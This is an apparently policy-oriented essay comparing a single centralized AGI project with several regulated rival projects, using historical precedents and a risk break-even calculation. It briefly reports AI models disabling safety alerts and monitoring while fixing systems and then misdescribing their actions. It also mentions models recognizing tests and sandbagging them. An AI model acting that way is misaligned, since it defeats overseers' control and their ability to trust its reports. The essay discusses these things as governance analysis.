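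MAGIC would limit its power partly by going slowly. It would start with systems about as capable as existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it could not. Its first products would be scientific discoveries, such as new medicines, from narrow AI systems. But its secrecy would make abuse harder to expose. Scientists would work in separate compartments, face possible imprisonment for revealing secrets, and agree not to work on similar projects after they left.

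*Taking control* (2023), which also calls for MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight," with innovation going ahead once world leaders and AI experts judge it safe and beneficial. Many world leaders do not answer to voters, so this oversight by governments may not be democratic. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside the political feasibility of the ban and the rules needed to enforce it. They discuss how MAGIC's members could stop outsiders from building AGI in much more detail than how the members could stop MAGIC itself.

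"CERN for AI" is a looser idea. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage notes that his definition leaves open which countries would take part, whether the project would be a government agency, and how it would make decisions. The name could apply to either a laboratory that shares its research with the world or a secret consortium with a monopoly.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a European institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. A board of member countries would have ultimate control. One independent expert board would check that the institution kept to its mission, and another would advise on scaling up and deploying its systems. European countries would be the main members, possibly with trusted partners such as Canada.

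This institution would not stop American or Chinese companies from building AI, so it would not be the world's only AI project. If its boards failed, people could still use other systems, and other developers could expose its mistakes. The same boards would have a much harder job at an institution with a monopoly.

### Selling the internal model

Cotra wants to limit what an AI company can do with its lead. She thinks keeping several companies at the same level would be hard to arrange and would leave less time for safety work. In June 2026 she instead suggested requiring developers to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

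If the first rule worked, courts, auditors, police forces and other companies would have a better chance of defending themselves against the developer, because they could use the same AI. Inspectors could enforce the rule by comparing the models running on the developer's computers with those on sale. They would also need to watch prices, because the developer could offer a model at a price nobody would pay.

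Access to the same model does not mean equal power, however. A developer with most of the chips might run a million copies while its customers could afford a few thousand. Developers also normally train the public version of a model to refuse help with things like biological weapons. An equal-access rule that allowed such differences could let the developer keep an advantage in weapons research and hacking, but one that required identical versions could let criminals buy the dangerous one.

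### An AI that obeys the law

Cotra's second rule would build the limit into the AI by training it to refuse to help the developer's chief executive seize power, even if no inspector was watching. But anyone who can retrain the system can undo this, so she also wants controls that would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to retrain it secretly. For example, a developer could require several people to approve every change to a model, and could keep records that none of them could alter.

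It would be hard to know whether the training had worked. A test can show what an AI does when someone pretends to be planning a coup, but the AI may recognize the test. Cotra says both of her rules would need a third party to verify compliance. In a national project, that party could not simply be another agency under the president.

The law may also be unclear, as Davidson noted about conflicts between a president and the courts. An international project would have to choose between several countries' laws, though Forethought's draft treaty suggests at least one limit that all the countries might accept, that the AI must not be loyal to a single country or person. And a government with enough power could change the law, so an AI that always obeyed the current law would protect people only as well as the legislature did.

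### Publishing what the AI can do

In his post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo proposes rules meant to make a secret AGI project impossible. He asks company heads to promise publicly not to build AGI in secret. Once a developer's models reached certain scores on agreed tests, it would have to publish its best internal results on all important measures of capability. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model still in internal use. The developer would also keep an up-to-date safety case public, and its employees could criticize the safety case online without asking permission.

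One proposal would start with voluntary promises and then add regulations. A regulator could impose fines, but publicity might be the stronger protection. If a developer suddenly cut off 10,000 researchers, they would all know that something had changed. Congress and the public would also find out about dangerous capabilities before the developer had finished using them to build something better.

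A determined developer might avoid running the tests that triggered the rules, train a model to do badly on them, or give researchers a different model from the one it used. Kokotajlo expects that a president who knew the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor. He also acknowledges that the same few people would still make the final decisions. Disclosure can show a legislature that it needs to act, but cannot force the project to stop.

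California has adopted a much weaker version of some of these ideas. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects certain whistleblowers. Developers must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state. But the law does not give thousands of researchers access to internal models, and the largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that expects to build AGI.

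### How Intelsat reduced American control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the organization that inspired MacAskill's plan. In the early 1960s, the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Congress instead created a private company, COMSAT, to build one with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement and promised to negotiate permanent terms later.

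| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | MacAskill's AGI plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | No more than 40% | 52% |
| American power over important decisions | Needed another 12.5% of votes, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | Needed more support from other members | Would need two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders |
| Who manages the work | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
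| Competing systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure | No frontier training without permission |

The United States kept the promise, although its negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. When that period ended after eight and a half years, the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes and gave up management of the system.

It had good reasons to do so. Much of its purpose was to win goodwill in the Cold War, which it would have lost by imposing a system on everyone. It also needed other countries to provide radio frequencies and ground stations. Everybody expected the American technical lead to shrink, so European governments could accept poor terms at first and wait for a stronger bargaining position.

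In an AGI project, by contrast, the United States' lead might grow during the interim period. The country currently needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to get advanced chips, which gives other countries more leverage than they had over satellites, but AGI might help it replace those suppliers. Forethought leaves open whether anything could make a member keep its commitments once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

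The stakes were also much lower. A country that controlled Intelsat could influence telephone calls and television but could not use the satellites to disarm its partners. Armed forces set up separate systems for their secret communications, so the United States never had to share control of its most sensitive systems.

Both votes and competition limited Intelsat's power. National satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s, and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatized it in 2001. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multinational project could stop its technology from spreading. Such spread would weaken the project's monopoly, much as competition weakened Intelsat's, but any dangers of the technology would spread too.

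### Atomic energy after 1945

At the end of World War II the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the State Department by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should own uranium mines and run all plants that could make bomb material. The group thought inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation.

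They also wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own territory. MacAskill would distribute data centers for the same reason. This protection suits uranium plants better, though, because a country that seizes a plant still needs time to produce a bomb, while a thief can copy an AI model in hours.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls came into effect. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first, and would not give up its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never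 adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Stalin had already ordered an all-out bomb program, so perhaps no plan would have worked. But each side also wanted the other to give up its protection first. China would face a similar demand under MacAskill's plan, since it would have to stop frontier training in exchange for promises from an American-controlled project. The profits and AI services might make this more attractive than Baruch's offer, but they would not remove the fear that the project could break its promises later.

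Control of atomic energy inside the United States was more successful. A law of August 1946 gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly over bomb material. It also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." The committee had access to secrets, its own staff and great influence over legislation. Because the commission needed money from Congress every year, it could not ignore the committee.

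However, the committee became an enthusiastic supporter of the work it was supposed to oversee. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb, and the committee often wanted more weapons and reactors than the commission did. Other members of Congress knew too little to argue. The commission told people living downwind of its Nevada test site that the fallout was not dangerous, and Congress did not apologize to them until 1990. In 1974 Congress split up the commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and in 1977 it abolished the committee.

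The Atomic Energy Commission answered to elected politicians for three decades, but most of them shared its aims. An AGI project could have the same problem if it were overseen by a permanent committee whose members gained influence as the project grew. Congress could reduce the problem by replacing members regularly and reserving some seats for critics. But Congress had 30 years to notice what was wrong with its oversight of the commission, and an intelligence explosion might leave it only months.

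The closest precedent for giving allies a say is Britain's right, under a secret 1943 agreement with the United States, to consent to the use of the bomb. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement when they passed the 1946 law that cut off most of the exchange of atomic information with Britain. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have more of their shared uranium in return for limited technical cooperation.

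The requirement for British consent had rested on a private promise between two leaders, one of whom was dead and the other out of office by the end of the war. Uranium gave Britain more leverage because the Americans still needed it, but Britain could bargain with it only once. A treaty that Congress had publicly approved would be harder to forget. Even so, allies in an AGI project would probably be better protected by controlling chips, computers and parts of the weights than by a right to be consulted.

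### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI had an unusual limit on its power. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not to its investors. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal authority to do this without the investors' permission.

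The board gave few details, and support for Altman grew quickly. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis had put in doubt. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had voted against him stayed on the board.

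A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Whether or not the decision was right, the directors could not make it last, because they could not stop the staff from leaving and Microsoft supplied the money and computers. If they had kept to it, they might have ended up in charge of a company with almost no staff while the same people built AI somewhere else.

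Employees of a single project would have no competing laboratory to join, so its board could more easily survive a staff revolt. But employees would also lose their best means of resisting a bad board or a reckless director. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in support of their chief executive, and the staff of another project might need to make the same threat to oppose theirs.

The crisis also took place while OpenAI still depended on human researchers. If AI did most of the work, a threat by 700 people to resign would matter much less, and the outcome would depend on whose instructions the AI followed. Forethought worries that a chief executive with AGI might ignore the board. To prevent this, the directors would need their own control over the computers and over changes to the model, and would need to test it before a crisis. If they could only vote, they would have to rely on the chief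 executive to give up the system voluntarily, even though the chief executive could keep running it without anyone else's cooperation.

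## Would several rival projects be safer?

A single project with weak limits on its power might still be the better choice if several competing projects would be more dangerous. It might also be the only choice, if one of the competitors would eventually win and leave the world with a single project that nobody had designed.

### Would one project emerge anyway?

In an appendix to their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson respond to people who think a single Western project is inevitable. They agree that if it were, it would be better to start working on a good version now. But they aren't convinced by any of the usual arguments that it is inevitable.

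One argument is that if each generation of AI needs more chips and electricity than the last, only one organization may be able to afford the next. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. A second company has a reason to enter if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training, because half the revenue would cover its costs. For example, if training a frontier model costs $100 billion and total revenue is $250 billion, two companies that split the revenue equally would both make money.

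However, competition also lowers prices. If the market is worth $250 billion to a monopolist but only $160 billion when two companies compete, each gets $80 billion and loses money if its costs are higher than that. For both to profit, their combined revenue at the lower prices has to be more than twice what each spends. OpenAI and Anthropic are both hurrying to sell shares to the public, according to 龙玥 (Long Yue), so investors will soon show whether they expect the market to support both.

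Hadshar and Davidson add that the law discourages monopolies. This is true of mergers, but American law does not forbid a company from becoming a monopoly by building a better product, so it would do little to stop one developer from pulling ahead.

The more serious argument for inevitability is that once AI can improve itself, the leader might turn a few months' lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned about this but think governments could prevent it through outside oversight of the leader, cheap public access to models nearly as good as its best, and forced sales of slightly weaker models to competitors. They believe these measures could make the risk very low if governments implemented them well, but they do not estimate how likely governments are to do so. The measures would have to be in force before the leader pulled away, because afterward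 it could ignore them.

The remaining argument is that governments will take over AGI for national security reasons. Hadshar and Davidson expect heavy government involvement, but point out that a government can also work through defense contracts and partnerships with several companies. On September 29, 2026, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards among its terms, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding. The accord fits Hadshar and Davidson's view because the administration worked with several companies without merging them, though it might act differently in an emergency.

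### Whoever chooses the goals

Kokotajlo, who wants AGI developers to be much more open, thinks there is a real alternative in which power never becomes extremely concentrated. Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, replied to the AI Futures Project post that he did not see one. He argued that once an aligned superintelligence exists, its goals and limits determine who has power, so the people who choose those goals beforehand hold all the power, however many projects there were at the start.

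Ruthenis also saw no good way to let everyone choose. He thought no existing method of combining people's preferences works faithfully for all of humanity, and he had a low opinion of elections. He expected that if a developer publicly set up a democratic process, the US government would take it over or the result would be close to random.

In his view, this leaves three possibilities. A small group could decide, and everyone else would have to hope that it acted well, perhaps by asking the AI to work out what humanity wants. The decision could come from an unreliable process, such as a flawed vote or a free-for-all after someone published the AGI. Or people could stop building superintelligence and try to enhance human intelligence, which would be slower and naturally more decentralized.

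He thought a small group might agree on an AI loyal to all of humanity even if few of its members wanted one, because the selfish members would have to act public-spirited to stop the idealists from ganging up on them. But the group would still be making the decision. Another reader suggested pausing AI until somebody found a reliable way to combine people's preferences, then writing that method into law and resuming. Ruthenis asked who would carry this out, given how many good ideas about government go unused.

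Ruthenis's conclusion follows if one superintelligence becomes so capable that no other system can check it. If three companies had systems of similar ability, with goals chosen by different people, none of those people would hold all the power. So his argument depends on one system getting that far ahead, and anything that prevented that would also answer it.

He also treats small groups as more alike than they are. In MacAskill's plan, nine governments would need a two-thirds vote to change an AI's values. Those governments are a small group, but citizens can vote most of them out, which they cannot do to a chief executive. Even if elections are a poor way to find out what people want, they are a fairly good way to remove leaders, as long as nobody has made the AI's goals permanent.

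### Staying level leaves less time

Rival projects can check each other only if their models stay similarly capable. Recently they have, and in June 2026 Cotra described ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable, though the companies' unreleased models could be further apart.

But as Cotra notes, the same closeness leaves less time to align the systems and keep them under control. A leader whose nearest rival is 13 weeks behind will lose its lead if it spends more than 13 weeks on extra precautions.

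*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If Anthropic had a 13-week lead, this precaution would use up almost half of it.

Competition can also encourage safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top." When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Hadshar and Davidson expect competition to have similar benefits, such as more published safety research from companies that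 want to look responsible.

Amodei admits that the effect is greatest when a company is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also bases his claim on his own impression of Anthropic's recruiting. Job candidates and customers can reward only the practices they know about, so a company could gain a good reputation for its published research while skimping on tests that outsiders can't see.

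Voluntary restraint has so far been limited. Anthropic says it will not use each model that advances the frontier in research aimed at making future models more capable for the first 14 days after training that model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

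Häggström supposes that Claude might reach a critical level of capability after six more generations. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using older models. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step. Anthropic could lose its lead if it waited much longer, unless its rivals waited too.

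Kokotajlo's openness proposals might make the race even closer. Openness could show competitors which research directions work, and one reader of his post worried that it would also help them raise money and let them train their models on the leader's outputs. Another reader thought that investors and people in the industry already knew most of what would be published, so publication would mainly inform everyone else. There was also a concern that a rule requiring openness would help reckless companies learn from careful ones, although it would be useful for careful companies to learn from reckless ones.

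### Rivals with common rules

OpenAI argues for shared rules on the grounds that if all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its place. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost."

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. 龙玥 (Long Yue) writes that the authority would support independent evaluators working inside each company and set common rules for reporting safety practices and incidents. The companies have not agreed whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to outside organizations.

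Common reporting could be useful even without tests. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October. While helping to repair systems, OpenAI's models wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring, then gave answers that did not match what they had done. If other companies heard about such failures promptly, they could check their own models for the same behavior. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, also proposes common measurements and incident reporting between countries.

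Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30 for limits on superintelligence would need a way to measure how capable a system is. They favor perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i before seeing it. (Models actually predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same.) If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

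Perplexity is easy to measure, and all developers could use the same text. But a company can train a model to be much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss dangerous improvements. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which is closer to the danger but harder to quantify.

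The September accord relies mostly on the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei instead outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally.

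Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, doubts in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that American rules alone could make the risk very small. He thinks this would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

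Merging the American companies would not solve this problem. Pooling the country's chips might give a national project a somewhat larger lead, but probably not one of many years.

### The antitrust problem

An agreement among competitors to slow AI development may be illegal. For example, if the heads of several AI companies publicly supported slower development, their customers could sue and claim that these statements amounted to an agreement.

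The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. Companies that separately decide to slow down do not break it, even if each expects the others to do the same. The customers would therefore need evidence of an actual agreement, and similar public statements by several executives would be fairly weak evidence. Companies are also allowed to lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down.

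A private promise by all the leading companies not to train a larger model before a certain date would be much riskier legally. It would resemble an agreement among manufacturers to delay a better product, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case about a professional society that had banned its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court rejected the claim that competition itself was too dangerous and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

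Sharing safety research or incident reports should be easier to defend, because it does not restrict what anyone sells. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government can also cite it as a defense in an antitrust case. In 2020 the government used that part of the law to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

Antitrust law makes a joint slowdown legally risky and gives regulators a reason to block a merger, but it leaves each company free to speed up on its own. A law that limited the pace of development equally for every company would remove most of the legal risk of slowing down together, since the companies would be complying with the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

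### Does coordination create a central authority?

Such a law would also need somebody to enforce it. Hadshar and Davidson's examples of good governance for several projects include a central body that must approve the training of any significantly more capable AI. This body would hold much of the veto power that critics fear in a single project. It could favor one company or hold others back, and a president who controlled it could decide who built the most advanced AI.

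A central regulator would not have an AGI of its own. If it were corrupt, it could stop a company from training a model, but it could not order millions of AI workers to design weapons or run a propaganda campaign. The companies would still have the money to challenge it in court and the expertise to explain its misconduct to legislators. A central regulator is therefore less dangerous than a central developer, as long as it cannot take over the systems it inspects.

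The companies might also take over the regulator. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department stop the training or use of some dangerous models and would require at least two independent safety assessments a year. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang say it would burden newer developers and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's established companies control the rules. Zuckerberg and Huang have commercial interests too, but established companies have gained control of safety standards before.

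A standards authority founded by three leading AI companies would need enough independent members to prevent companies from packing its votes. In 1980, steel companies recruited more than 200 people to join an American fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, because it would compete with their steel conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the association's role in setting standards did not protect the steel companies from antitrust law. The AI authority would also have to vary its tests, because if every developer trained its models to pass the same ones, a flaw the tests missed could spread to the whole industry.

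Companies can ignore a voluntary authority just when slowing down would hurt them most. An authority that can compel them has some of a single project's power, but people outside it would still have AI and a way to resist it.

### Verdicts for and against

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralizing because of the danger of concentrated power and because they doubt that centralizing would do much to prevent AI takeover. They think regulation could feasibly limit the worst effects of racing between Western companies. They are very uncertain, but they say no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

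They say they could be wrong if, for example, regulation fails, someone finds a reliable way to limit a single project's power, or AI itself is more dangerous than they think. They put the risk from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates, and they have not modeled how a higher figure would change their conclusion.

They point out that both alternatives depend on the US government doing a good job. A government that regulated several companies badly would probably also run a single project badly. It is therefore misleading to compare a well-run single project with a chaotic race, or well-regulated companies with a corrupt national project.

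MacAskill tentatively favors an international project, mainly as an alternative to an American project or to a company that becomes dominant. Hadshar and Davidson ask whether to merge the Western projects at all. Their views need not conflict, because an international coalition could be better than a national project and still worse than several well-regulated companies. Hadshar has worked on both lines of research.

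The best-known recent case for a national project is still Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which argues that no startup could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies, so the government would have to step in. Aschenbrenner also thought that a chief executive with a superintelligence would be more dangerous than a government, because American courts, elections and the military chain of command have lasted more than two centuries, while nothing comparable limits a company.

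This is a good argument against a dominant company, but it is less convincing against several companies under public rules, since the same courts and elections would apply to them. Those institutions have also always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an illegal order, and AI might replace those soldiers and officials.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a middle option between one project and several rivals, a network of publicly governed laboratories in several democracies. They would coordinate their work but remain separate, so that the failure or corruption of one would not ruin the whole effort. This could keep some of the benefits of rivalry without the commercial race, but the laboratories would be much easier to merge later than companies with different owners.

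OpenAI favors competition. Its *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of commercial competition, and the company has also written that a future with broadly distributed power would be safer. OpenAI would lose its independence in a merger, so one would expect it to take this position whether or not the position is right.

### A break-even comparison

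A simple calculation shows how much of this disagreement depends on the risk of AI takeover. Centralizing is better only if

(severity of takeover × fall in takeover risk) + (severity of misuse × fall in misuse risk) > severity of a power grab × rise in power-grab risk

Misuse here means a catastrophe caused by someone who steals or buys access to dangerous AI. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a takeover has a severity of 1, a power grab 0.6 and catastrophic misuse 0.5. A power grab has a lower severity than a takeover because people would survive it and might one day regain their freedom.

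Suppose also that replacing several projects with one well-reviewed project cuts the risk of takeover by a fifth and the risk of misuse from 4% to 3%, but raises the risk of a power grab from 10% to 15%. The higher risk of a power grab counts as a loss of 3 points (5 percentage points times 0.6), and the lower risk of misuse counts as a gain of half a point.

If the risk of AI takeover with several projects is 5%, cutting it by a fifth gains one percentage point. The total gain is then 1.5 points, and several projects are better. If the risk is 40%, the same cut gains 8 points, the total gain is 8.5, and the single project is better. The two options are equally good at a takeover risk of 12.5%. A lasting power grab also requires that the AI not take over first, but allowing for this lowers the break-even point only slightly, to about 12%.

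The break-even point also depends on the severity assigned to a power grab. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover would give both a severity of 1, and the break-even point would rise to 22.5%.

Even if takeover risk is high, a single project is worthwhile only if centralizing reduces that risk enough. If centralizing did not reduce it at all, the single project would be the worse choice at any estimate of the risk, because its only gain would be half a point from less misuse. This is close to Hadshar and Davidson's view of a Western project that provoked China to race harder. At a takeover risk of 40%, the project would have to cut the risk by more than about 6% of its original value. At 5%, it would have to cut it by more than half.

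How much a single project would reduce the danger from haste depends on which of the four kinds it is. A dominant company would have to win a race to become the only project, so much of that danger would come before anyone benefited from having a single project. A merger could end the race between its members sooner. An international project that included China might reduce the danger most, but it would also leave the fewest outsiders able to resist a power grab by its leaders.

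Secrecy could change the result. Suppose Kokotajlo is right that a secret project would be more likely to miss signs of misalignment, and that this outweighs the benefit of not having to race. The risk of takeover then rises by a tenth instead of falling by a fifth. The risk of a power grab rises further, to 20%, because outsiders cannot see what the leaders are doing.

| Gain or loss from centralizing, in weighted percentage points | Reviewed project, 5% takeover risk | Reviewed project, 40% takeover risk | Secret project, 5% takeover risk | Secret project, 40% takeover risk |
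|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | +1.0 | +8.0 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| Misuse | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Power grab | −3.0 | −3.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Total | −1.5 | +5.5 | −6.0 | −9.5 |

The secret project is worse than several projects at either estimate, and it is worst when the risk of takeover is high. Even if secrecy did not raise the risk of takeover, a secret project with a 20% risk of a power grab would have to cut a 40% takeover risk by about 14% to be as safe as several projects. On these assumptions, the people most afraid of AI takeover have the most to gain from a single project that outsiders can examine and the most to lose from a secret one.
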